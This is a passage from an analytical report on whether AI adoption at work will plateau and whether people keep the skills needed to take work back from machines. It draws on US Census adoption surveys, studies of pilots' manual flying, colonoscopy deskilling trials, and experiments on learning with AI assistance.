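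As with bank tellers, a steady headcount would not mean that people could take the work back. If AI did half the work on each claim and the number of claims doubled, the same staff could handle only half the claims by hand.

### Preferences, laws and old equipment

Some customers want a person even when a machine is cheaper, but many of these preferences fade once the alternative improves. Schickling reports that 36% of American bank customers mainly used branches in 2007, compared with 9% in 2025. Many of those who left may have used branches only because they had no better option. Preferences last longer where people enjoy the activity itself, as with driving manual sports cars, or value the human contact. But few people enjoy settling insurance claims, and customers may not care who checks the paperwork.

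Law can hold back a technology even when it is cheap and works well. In 2000, the United States gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as ink ones, and Schickling credits this change with helping to make fully digital banking possible. Brookings, a Washington think tank, credits the Check 21 Act of 2003 with letting people deposit cheques by phone. Teller jobs did not start falling until about 2010, so these laws removed an obstacle but did not set off the decline by themselves.

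A legal requirement doesn't weaken as AI gets cheaper, but the pressure to repeal it grows. In the worked example, a rule that people must do at least 10% of the task costs nothing when c is $1,000, because firms would choose that share anyway. When c is $10, obeying the rule costs each firm $10,100 instead of $2,000. Firms would then have good reason to lobby against the rule, or to satisfy it as cheaply as possible. If the law requires only a human signature, they can meet it with people who sign all day and never practise the work.

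Old equipment also delays automation, since a firm has little reason to replace machines that still work. This may matter less for AI than it did for gearboxes. Li and colleagues, following US government statistics, assume that custom software lasts five years, whereas a car can easily last twenty.

### How a plateau ends

Falling costs and better machines usually end a plateau in automation gradually. A new technology can end it more abruptly by making the task unnecessary. An electric car generally has no gears to change, so it no longer matters that some drivers liked changing them or did it well. Mobile banking had a similar effect on work at the bank counter.

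Estimates of how accurately AI can do today's tasks cannot predict when technology will change which tasks need doing. The model by Li and colleagues holds the set of tasks fixed, so it would not have predicted the changes smartphones brought. An insurer might stop needing claims handlers if sensors on a ship or in a warehouse triggered payments automatically. To take the work back, the insurer would then have to bring back the forms, inspections and procedures as well as the people.

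A plateau can also end because suppliers stop offering the old way. Suppose a carmaker spends $10 million a year on the extra parts, testing and approvals needed to offer a manual version. At 100,000 manual sales a year, that adds $100 to each car, but at 1,000 sales it adds $10,000. The higher price drives away more buyers, which raises the price again, until the carmaker drops the manual version. Wealthy enthusiasts may keep a few manual models on sale, but most drivers will no longer be able to buy one.

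Human work also relies on suppliers, including training courses. A course for claims handlers needs enough students each year to pay its teachers, and it may close while thousands of experienced handlers are still working. A small human share of the work can therefore be less stable than a large one, even if the cost of AI stops falling. Reopening the course would be slow, especially if the teachers had retired.

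Law, strong preferences and any real limit on computing for physical tasks protect human-run work the longest. High costs, small firms, growing demand and old equipment can delay automation for decades, but all of these delays can end as AI becomes cheaper and better. Law can also specify which work people do and how often. When automation depends on cost, people keep the tasks that are expensive to automate, and doing those tasks may be poor practice for taking over the rest.

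## Is AI heading for a long period of partial adoption?

AI use at work is still growing too fast to say it has plateaued. But so far AI mostly helps people with their tasks, and very few firms have let it take over many tasks completely. How long this lasts depends on how soon AI can do the rest of the work and how quickly organisations hand that work over, and forecasters disagree about both.

### How many firms use AI

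The best American figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 firms every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. Growth sped up, from 2.5 percentage points in the first 22 weeks to 4.8 points in the next 24.

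Large firms are still well ahead in AI use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use among firms with fewer than 20 staff barely changed between December and May. Use among firms with one to four staff seems to have risen since then, from under 20% to about 23%.

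Other counts are higher, mainly because they cover different firms or are based on weaker evidence of use. Ramp, a corporate card issuer, counts the customers that paid for an AI product in a given month. It argued in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) that spending is a better guide than a survey. But payment data exclude free tools and AI features inside other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) adds that a payment doesn't prove anyone uses the product. Ramp's customers are also probably more eager to try new software than most firms.

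The British government's figures come from 3,503 telephone interviews, described in *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) gives the results. The highest figure comes from a survey of senior executives in four countries, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Allen suggests that executives may now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

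| Count | Firms covered | What counts as adoption | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, compiled by Kent Applied | Representative sample of US employers | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 17.3% in November 2025 | 24.6% in early October 2026 |
| US Census Bureau, averaged by Willison | US employers with 250 or more staff | The same | About 30% in early 2026 | 40.7% in early October 2026 |
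| Ramp | Its own US customers | A payment for an AI product that month | 46.6% in January 2026 | 55.9% in September 2026 |
| UK government, reported by Ingham | Representative sample of UK businesses | Use of at least one AI technology | 16% in the previous year's survey | 32% in early 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | An executive's report that the firm uses AI | None | 69% in winter 2025–26 |

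Every measure of AI adoption that has an earlier figure for comparison shows fast growth. But some measures of the share of firms using AI will soon have little room left to grow. Yotzov and colleagues found that 75% of executives expect their firms to use AI within three years, only six percentage points more than the share who say their firms already do. The share of firms using AI could level off while the amount of work AI does keeps rising.

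The British survey also shows that an apparent ceiling on AI adoption can move quickly. The share of businesses saying that AI was not relevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year. Someone who assumed that such businesses would never adopt AI would have put the ceiling at 49% in the first survey and 62% in the second.

### A false plateau in 2025

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked a narrower question about AI use "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker who used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that adoption under that wording rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025.

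Growth in AI use then appeared to stop. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which the share of large firms using AI fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Two months later, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that AI use weighted by employment had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy".

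There were reasons for doubt even then. Allen's figures imply that only about 440 of the roughly 20,000 firms answering each survey had 250 or more staff. With so few large firms, a single survey could easily be off by three percentage points, and a six-survey average by more than one point. Allen also examined a separate survey of workers, in which AI use at work grew fastest in the quarter to November 2025, just as commentators were writing about flimsy demand.

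The Bureau broadened its question to cover "any of its business functions" on 17 November 2025, and the new wording caused measured adoption to jump to about 18%. The change also ended the old series, so nobody can know whether the dip would have lasted another few months. But adoption among large firms rose from about 30% to 41% on the new question during 2026, which rules out the long stall that some people saw in the earlier figures.

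In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. The first two surveys with the new term gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so it has made no obvious difference yet. Still, two changes of wording within a year make it harder to tell whether adoption has levelled off.

### What AI does inside firms

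A firm that uses AI may use it in only a small part of its work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census Bureau's working paper, covers a longer set of questions that the Bureau asked last winter. Among firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Firms were least likely to use it in production, distribution and sourcing.

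The survey also asked how AI had affected people's tasks. Tabarrok reports that among firms using AI, 44% said it supplemented or enhanced work an employee already did, 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a task nobody had been doing. The working paper's best-known figure is that 66% of users rely on AI solely to assist with tasks. That can't be a share of the same group, since only 44% reported any assistance. The 66% probably excludes firms that reported no effect on tasks. By either measure, AI assisted people with their tasks far more often than it took those tasks over.

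Among the firms where AI had replaced any tasks, about 71% said it had replaced a small number, 22% a moderate number, and 7.1% a large number. That last share was 2.4% in the survey two years earlier. Since 18% of firms used AI, and a tenth of those had let it replace any tasks, AI had taken over a large number of tasks in roughly one US firm in 800, though that share could grow quickly.

Job cuts were also rare. In the same survey, 2.0% of firms said AI had reduced their total employment over the previous six months, and 2.3% said AI had increased it. Similarly, more than 90% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment over three years. Both surveys may miss jobs that firms never filled, which matters most for young workers. They also predate the past year's best models.

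Job cuts seem to be linked more to how firms reorganise than to employees using chatbots. In the working paper, firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report cuts. Once the analysis accounted for those differences, the number of tasks workers used AI for had no significant link to cuts. These are only correlations, but they suggest that AI's larger effects may be yet to come, because 64% of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use it.

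People also spend little time using AI. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. According to Allen, only 12% of American workers used generative AI for work every day in November 2025, less than a third of those who used it at all.

People and AI therefore mostly share jobs today, with people still doing most of the work. Taking work back is easy for now because these firms have handed over so little. If every AI system failed tomorrow, nearly all of them could carry on, although more slowly. In the British survey, only 14% of businesses rated AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations.

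### How fast could the rest follow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were tools that people controlled. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four steps in their argument: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and then organisations and laws change to make proper use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

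The last step is slow because many people have to agree. An insurer can buy a claims system in a week, but it also has to decide who answers for a wrong decision, rewrite its procedures and satisfy its regulator. Narayanan compares this to electrification, which required factories to reorganise. Slow adoption also slows the development of AI, because AI has to learn some kinds of work by doing them. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades.

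This argument can hold even as models improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but still expect the speed of the transformation to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. The Census figures fit that view, since most adopters have left their businesses as they were. But the figures would look much the same at the start of a rapid takeover of work by AI, so they are weak evidence for that view.

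A serious objection to expecting a long period of partial adoption is that much of the work of reorganising a firm is office work, such as connecting software to old files, writing new procedures and retraining staff. Sufficiently capable AI could do a lot of this. New competitors could also speed up adoption even if existing firms are reluctant. For example, a new insurer built around AI would have no old procedures to rewrite and could take customers from established insurers. Regulators and customers would still be obstacles, but the slowest firms would no longer determine how fast adoption happens.

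The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", expects AI to become that capable very soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the contributors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reason that when AI does AI research, each round of improvements speeds up the next. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

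In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes this possibility seriously, saying that his framework holds unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. But he also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The researcher Ege Erdil falls between these positions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation could plausibly arrive more than a decade after superb AI researchers do, because physical work also needs robots, factories to build them and experience in real workplaces.

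These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will be able to do certain things, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly describe how fast organisations will use it. AI could outperform every claims handler in 2028 and still settle only half of all claims in 2035. The main disagreement is over whether AI that can replace top experts would also remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Past adoption figures can't resolve this, because no firm has been able to buy such a system.

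### How long coexistence might last

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people and AI will share most kinds of work for decades, though the jobs may change a great deal. Erdil's median implies that the last work will be automated in about 14 years, with an even chance that it takes longer, and many office tasks would presumably be automated much earlier. On the AI Futures Project's timeline, AI could be better than people at nearly all office work within about two years. Any long period of shared work after that would depend on law, customers' preferences, slow organisations or a deliberate choice to keep people involved.

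The length of partial adoption affects who could take the work back. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about a third of today's workers will have retired by 2040 and three quarters within 30 years. The main danger would therefore be skill decay in a short period and never-skilling in a long one. A slow transition gives people more time to prepare, but they will keep the ability to do the work only if newcomers continue to learn it.

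### What would show a plateau?

Detecting even a low ceiling on adoption will take at least two more years of Census figures. If adoption follows the S-curve that Griliches used for hybrid corn, drawn through the figures for November 2025 and October 2026, a ceiling of 100% of firms would put it at 35% in October 2027 and 47% a year later. With a ceiling of 50%, it would reach 33% and then 40%. The two-point gap in 2027 would be hard to distinguish from the survey's ordinary fluctuations, but the gap of about seven points in 2028 should be clear if the Bureau does not change the survey question.

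Firms' own plans may give an earlier signal. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares how many firms expected to use AI with how many did six months later. Expectations were too high in 2023 but nearly accurate by late 2025, when just over 20% of firms expected to use AI and just over 21% later did. If expected use fell to the level of current use and stayed there, that would suggest a plateau. The information sector, which includes software and publishing, was close to that point in May 2026, when 39.7% of its firms used AI and about 42% expected to within six months. Neither figure had changed significantly since December. Half a year is too short to call this a plateau, as the mistake in 2025 showed.

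Stronger evidence would come from firms that already use AI. If the number of functions and the share of tasks that AI takes over in these firms barely changed for several years while models kept getting better and cheaper, organisations or laws would probably be holding adoption back. If models had also stopped improving, the plateau might end as soon as they resumed improving.

Firms could also track directly how much work AI does without people. An insurer would only have to record each month how many claims of each kind its staff settle from start to finish. If many firms published such records, anyone could see whether automation had stopped and which work people still practised.

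## Do skilled people keep a skill they use only some of the time?

Pilots and doctors who share their work with machines keep much of their skill, but some parts last better than others. Airline pilots who rarely fly by hand can still steer fairly well, yet almost all those in one experiment made mistakes when they had to navigate without a computer. Polish doctors who used AI on some days seemed to get worse on the days without it, although two other studies found no such loss. All these people had mastered the job before a machine took over part of it, so trainees who learn with the machine could do worse.

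### Skill without any practice

Research on skill decay usually follows people who stop practising altogether, so it suggests the worst case. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. For each month without use, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. Over a year, accuracy would fall by nearly one standard deviation, which would leave an average performer behind about five in six freshly trained people.

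People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, but took 13 months to lose half of their gains in speed. A worker who is out of practice may therefore work at nearly normal speed while making more mistakes, and a manager who tracks only how much work gets done would be slow to notice the mistakes.

These rates may be too high for someone with twenty years in the job, since they describe how fast people lose the gains from their initial training. They also cover only skills that involve movement. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the meta-analysis, excludes anything a person can show just by speaking or answering questions, which is most of what a claims handler does.

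Mental skills probably fade faster than physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found more decay in more mentally demanding tasks. A 1971 experiment found the same difference within a single job. Researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

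### A simple model of part-time practice

Mixed coexistence leaves people with some practice, so they should do better than this. A simple model with invented numbers gives an idea of how much better. S is a person's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for the best possible, and p is the share of full-time practice the person still gets. Skill changes over time according to

dS/dt = g p (1 − S) − d S

The first term is learning, which speeds up with practice and slows down as skill nears its maximum. The second is forgetting, which removes a fixed proportion of the remaining skill each year. Skill settles where the two cancel out:

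S = g p / (g p + d)

The table uses g = 4 a year, with two rates of forgetting. In the first, d is 0.4 a year, so a person who stopped practising would lose half the skill in 21 months. In the second, d is 1.28 a year, so they would lose half in 6.5 months, which is the time Tatel and Ackerman found for accuracy.

| Share of full-time practice | Skill with slow forgetting | Skill with fast forgetting |
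|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| A quarter | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| A tenth | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| A fiftieth | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The first reductions in the amount of practice do the least damage to skill. With slow forgetting, going from full practice to half lowers skill by 0.08, while going from half to a tenth lowers it by 0.33. A handler who settles a quarter of the usual number of claims keeps more than three quarters of a full-time handler's skill if forgetting is slow, but less than 60% if it is fast. The curve has the same shape at both rates, but the model can't be used to set a safe minimum of practice without measurements from the job in question.

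If forgetting is slow, an organisation could cut practice too far and see little wrong at first. A fully practised person who drops to a tenth of the practice would still have a skill level of 0.84 after three months, and would take about ten months to fall halfway to the new level. Recovery is quicker, and the same person would climb from 0.50 to 0.86 in six months after returning to full practice. That is encouraging for take-back, as long as the organisation can wait that long and has the work and the teachers ready.

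The model treats a job as one skill, but a job involves several skills, each with its own share of practice. The table's row for a quarter therefore does not apply to an insurer's staff who get only the awkward claims.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots' skills can fade unevenly. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers took away different automatic systems in turn and counted errors large enough to matter in a real flight.

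The pilots still steered well. In the hardest condition, they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. During the arrival they strayed from an assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% when the autopilot flew, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

Navigation was much worse. Without the navigation computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without error. Seven were well off the point where a pilot must decide whether to give up the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. Nearly all the pilots could still tune the old radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to keep consulting the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.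 Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings and then introduced faults into the instruments. The pilots noticed the faults more reliably than they dealt with them. Fifteen of the 16 pilots spotted a faulty heading indicator, but only nine worked out what was wrong. All 16 remarked on a faulty altimeter, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned altitude, though they had a working one to compare it with.

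Practice may partly explain why the pilots' manual skills held up better than their cognitive ones. Eleven pilots flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, while none ever practised navigating by radio beacon, so in the model's terms p was above zero for one skill and zero for the other. Practice can't be the whole explanation, because steering without the flight director also held up and hardly anyone practised it. The study also didn't test the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost.

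More precise measurements show that steering also suffers. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline. The airline rostered nearly all of them for the test, which avoids the risk that only confident pilots volunteer. Each had to land by hand after the autopilot failed. Seven captains (26%) strayed further from the ideal path than licensing rules allow, compared with two first officers (7%), and the captains' average error was more than twice as large.

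The captains had made 3.4 landings in the previous month and the first officers 16.6. The captains were also twenty years older on average and had left flight school about twenty years earlier, so lack of recent practice was only one possible cause. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) separated these causes better by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups, with captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less precisely, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Some of the gap could still come from the aircraft, since long-haul jets are much heavier.

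These results are consistent with the better steering that Casner and colleagues saw, because Casner's team counted only large errors, such as being more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while the German studies recorded every small drift from the path. With about a fifth as many landings, most long-haul captains still flew well enough to pass, but they were clearly less precise, and a quarter of them would have failed. An airline that needs every pilot to be able to land by hand would have to worry about that quarter, regardless of the average.

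Pilots may not know that their manual flying skills have declined. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their flying was below the standard for an American airline licence on all five. Asking staff whether they can still do the work by hand is therefore a poor substitute for having them do it.

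### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

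Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a relative drop of about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

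That is a large drop for such a short time, and the range of uncertainty is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Whether a patient had AI depended on the date, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to use or avoid it. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The doctors may not have been busier overall, because the study had never counted their screening work, but they were probably seeing a different mix of patients. The second group was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and contained more men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost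 no difference to the result. The reason for the examination is harder to adjust for, because it was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study also has no record of how long doctors spent looking, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

The figures for the days with AI add to the doubt. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Across 20 randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about eight points on average. If patients in the later period had fewer adenomas, that would lower the detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may instead have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had also got worse without it. Both explanations are possible, and after adjusting for age and sex, the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% is small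 enough that it could be chance.

The loss was also uneven. Detection fell by 12.1 points, from 39.7% to 27.6%, at the clinic with the highest rate, but by less than one point at the clinic with the lowest. Without the top clinic, the overall fall shrinks from 6.0 points to about 4.5, which chance could plausibly produce. The detection rate of the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. The best performers may have fallen furthest because they had more skill to lose. But unusually good results over three months also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, with or without AI, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

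There is no sign that the doctors missed more of the dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, although such growths are too rare for the study to detect a modest change. The drop in detections was probably mostly in small adenomas.

The study drew several published letters, and three of its authors replied that the work was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question. That seems fair, since the drop is large enough to take seriously but a change in the patients could explain much of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

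### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (any growth, including adenomas) of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them did worse at the end than at the beginning and three did better, as one would expect from chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved on the same measure while they had AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients they ended up about where they had started.

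This is better evidence on take-back than the Polish study, because the AI had actually been removed. But it doesn't rule out some loss of skill. The statistical range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be serious. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much, in which case removing it would have had little effect on them.

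Both studies could be right, since they measured different things. If AI made the Polish doctors careless about very small adenomas, a count of polyps of 5 mm or more would hardly show it. The timing also differed, since the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. But their trial included no unaided examinations during the AI phase, so it can't show whether detection fell and then recovered or never fell.

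*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) covers a situation like the one in Poland, but over a much longer period. It followed one Japanese hospital for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without, matched so that the patients were similar. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved, while the others stayed about the same.

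Doctors could improve over three years for ordinary reasons, which could hide some loss of skill from using AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, also points out that the team included developers of the AI system and that the study covered a single hospital. Still, a fall as large as the Polish one would have been hard to miss if it had lasted three years.

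The overall rate can hide changes in what doctors find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It attributes this to AI drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of important ones. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap in cancers, which are usually harder to miss than small polyps, so the two groups of patients may have differed despite the matching. But if the letter is even partly right, a doctor's detection rate could stay steady while the doctor got worse at finding the growths that matter most.

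### Lost skill or lost attention?

If the fall in Poland was real, it was too fast for ordinary forgetting to explain. After AI was introduced, doctors in the study did 47% of examinations without it. If examinations with AI gave them no practice at all, which is unrealistic, p would have fallen from 1 to 0.47. The model predicts that they would then lose about 4% of their skill over three months with slow forgetting and 12% with fast forgetting. The detection rate fell by 21%. This comparison is rough because the detection rate may not change in proportion to skill, but doctors with decades of experience would also be expected to forget slowly.

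A loss of attention could affect performance much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which people reading breast scans detected less when they expected computer support. Neither experiment quite matches the Polish case, where doctors could see that the AI was off. For lost attention to explain that case, a habit of waiting for the machine to mark something would have to carry over from one day to the next.

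A more favourable explanation is that doctors shifted their attention to other parts of the procedure. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. That would be a sensible way to work with AI, but it would leave patients worse off on days without it. The Polish data cannot confirm this explanation because they don't measure that other work.

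The pilot study offers some evidence that attention affects how well people keep a skill. Casner and colleagues interrupted pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot flew, and 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates get some practice from watching, and that the others miss this practice. But mind-wandering during a test may also cause mistakes directly, even if the pilot has forgotten nothing. The study had 16 pilots and no earlier test for comparison, so its results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

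If people have only stopped paying close attention, they may recover soon after the machine is permanently removed, and an organisation could take the work back at short notice, but if they have lost the skill, they will need months of practice. For oversight, lost attention is as bad as lost skill, because people have to look for a machine's mistakes to notice them.

A trial could distinguish lost attention from lost skill by randomly assigning experienced doctors to work with or without AI. Researchers would measure the doctors' unaided work throughout, then remove the AI and keep measuring for several more months. Lost attention should return within days or weeks, while lost skill should come back slowly, with practice. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI.

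Until someone runs such a trial, the usual advice is to schedule regular work with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this and separate records of how well staff do with and without AI. Regular unaided work should slow forgetting, especially if it covers the whole job, including the planning and fault-finding that pilots did worst. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI about half the time. If their detection really fell because they had stopped looking as hard, more days without AI might not have helped, and only the separate records would have revealed the problem.

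## Who learns the work once machines do most of it?

A skill can disappear when the current workers retire, even if none of them has lost it. Suppose an insurer stops training new claims handlers but keeps its experienced ones handling claims. If it tested them every year, their average score would hold steady or even rise. The tests would miss never-skilling, where new people never learn the job, because they only cover people who have already learned it.

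Beginners also lose practice sooner than experts, because AI tends to take over the routine cases that beginners learn on. Suppose 80 of every 100 claims are easy and 20 are hard. If AI settles 75 of the easy ones, people still settle the other 25, which include all 20 of the hard claims that experts handle but only 5 of the 80 that a beginner could start on.

### Learning with AI help

AI could make up for some of this by teaching, but experiments suggest that it can also stop people from learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers two short tasks using a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). The AI group was not significantly faster on average,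 but all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 engineers without AI did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. More than half of the engineers had been coding for at least seven years, so never-skilling can also affect experienced people when they take up something new.

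Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four engineers who had AI write everything finished fastest and averaged 39%. Four others, who kept asking it to check or repair their code, were the slowest and averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a year later.

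Keeping AI away from trainees may be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had clearer warnings, about 25% did.

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a larger trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than a control group on practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Other students used a guided tutor that gave hints instead of answers. They scored 127% higher than the control group in practice but about the same on the exam, so the tutor had no detectable effect on how much they learned.

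Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, describes a trial with 211 people in which an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In trials with 1,222 people, AI help lowered unaided performance by about 0.42. The gains were mostly among people who asked for explanations, and the losses mostly among those who asked for solutions. The largest improvement in the review, 0.98 standard deviations, came from a trial in which people practised empathic conversation, doing all the work themselves while AI assessed and guided them.

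Beginners can also learn something wrong and take it for real skill. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls this mis-skilling and cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than they were with no explanation. The students' confidence also no longer indicated whether they were right.

Exams without AI may be the simplest way to find out who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of reliance on AI generally improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. The paper suggests that contests banning AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. Another possible explanation is that the most talented programmers improve however they practise.

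### Why customer support agents did better

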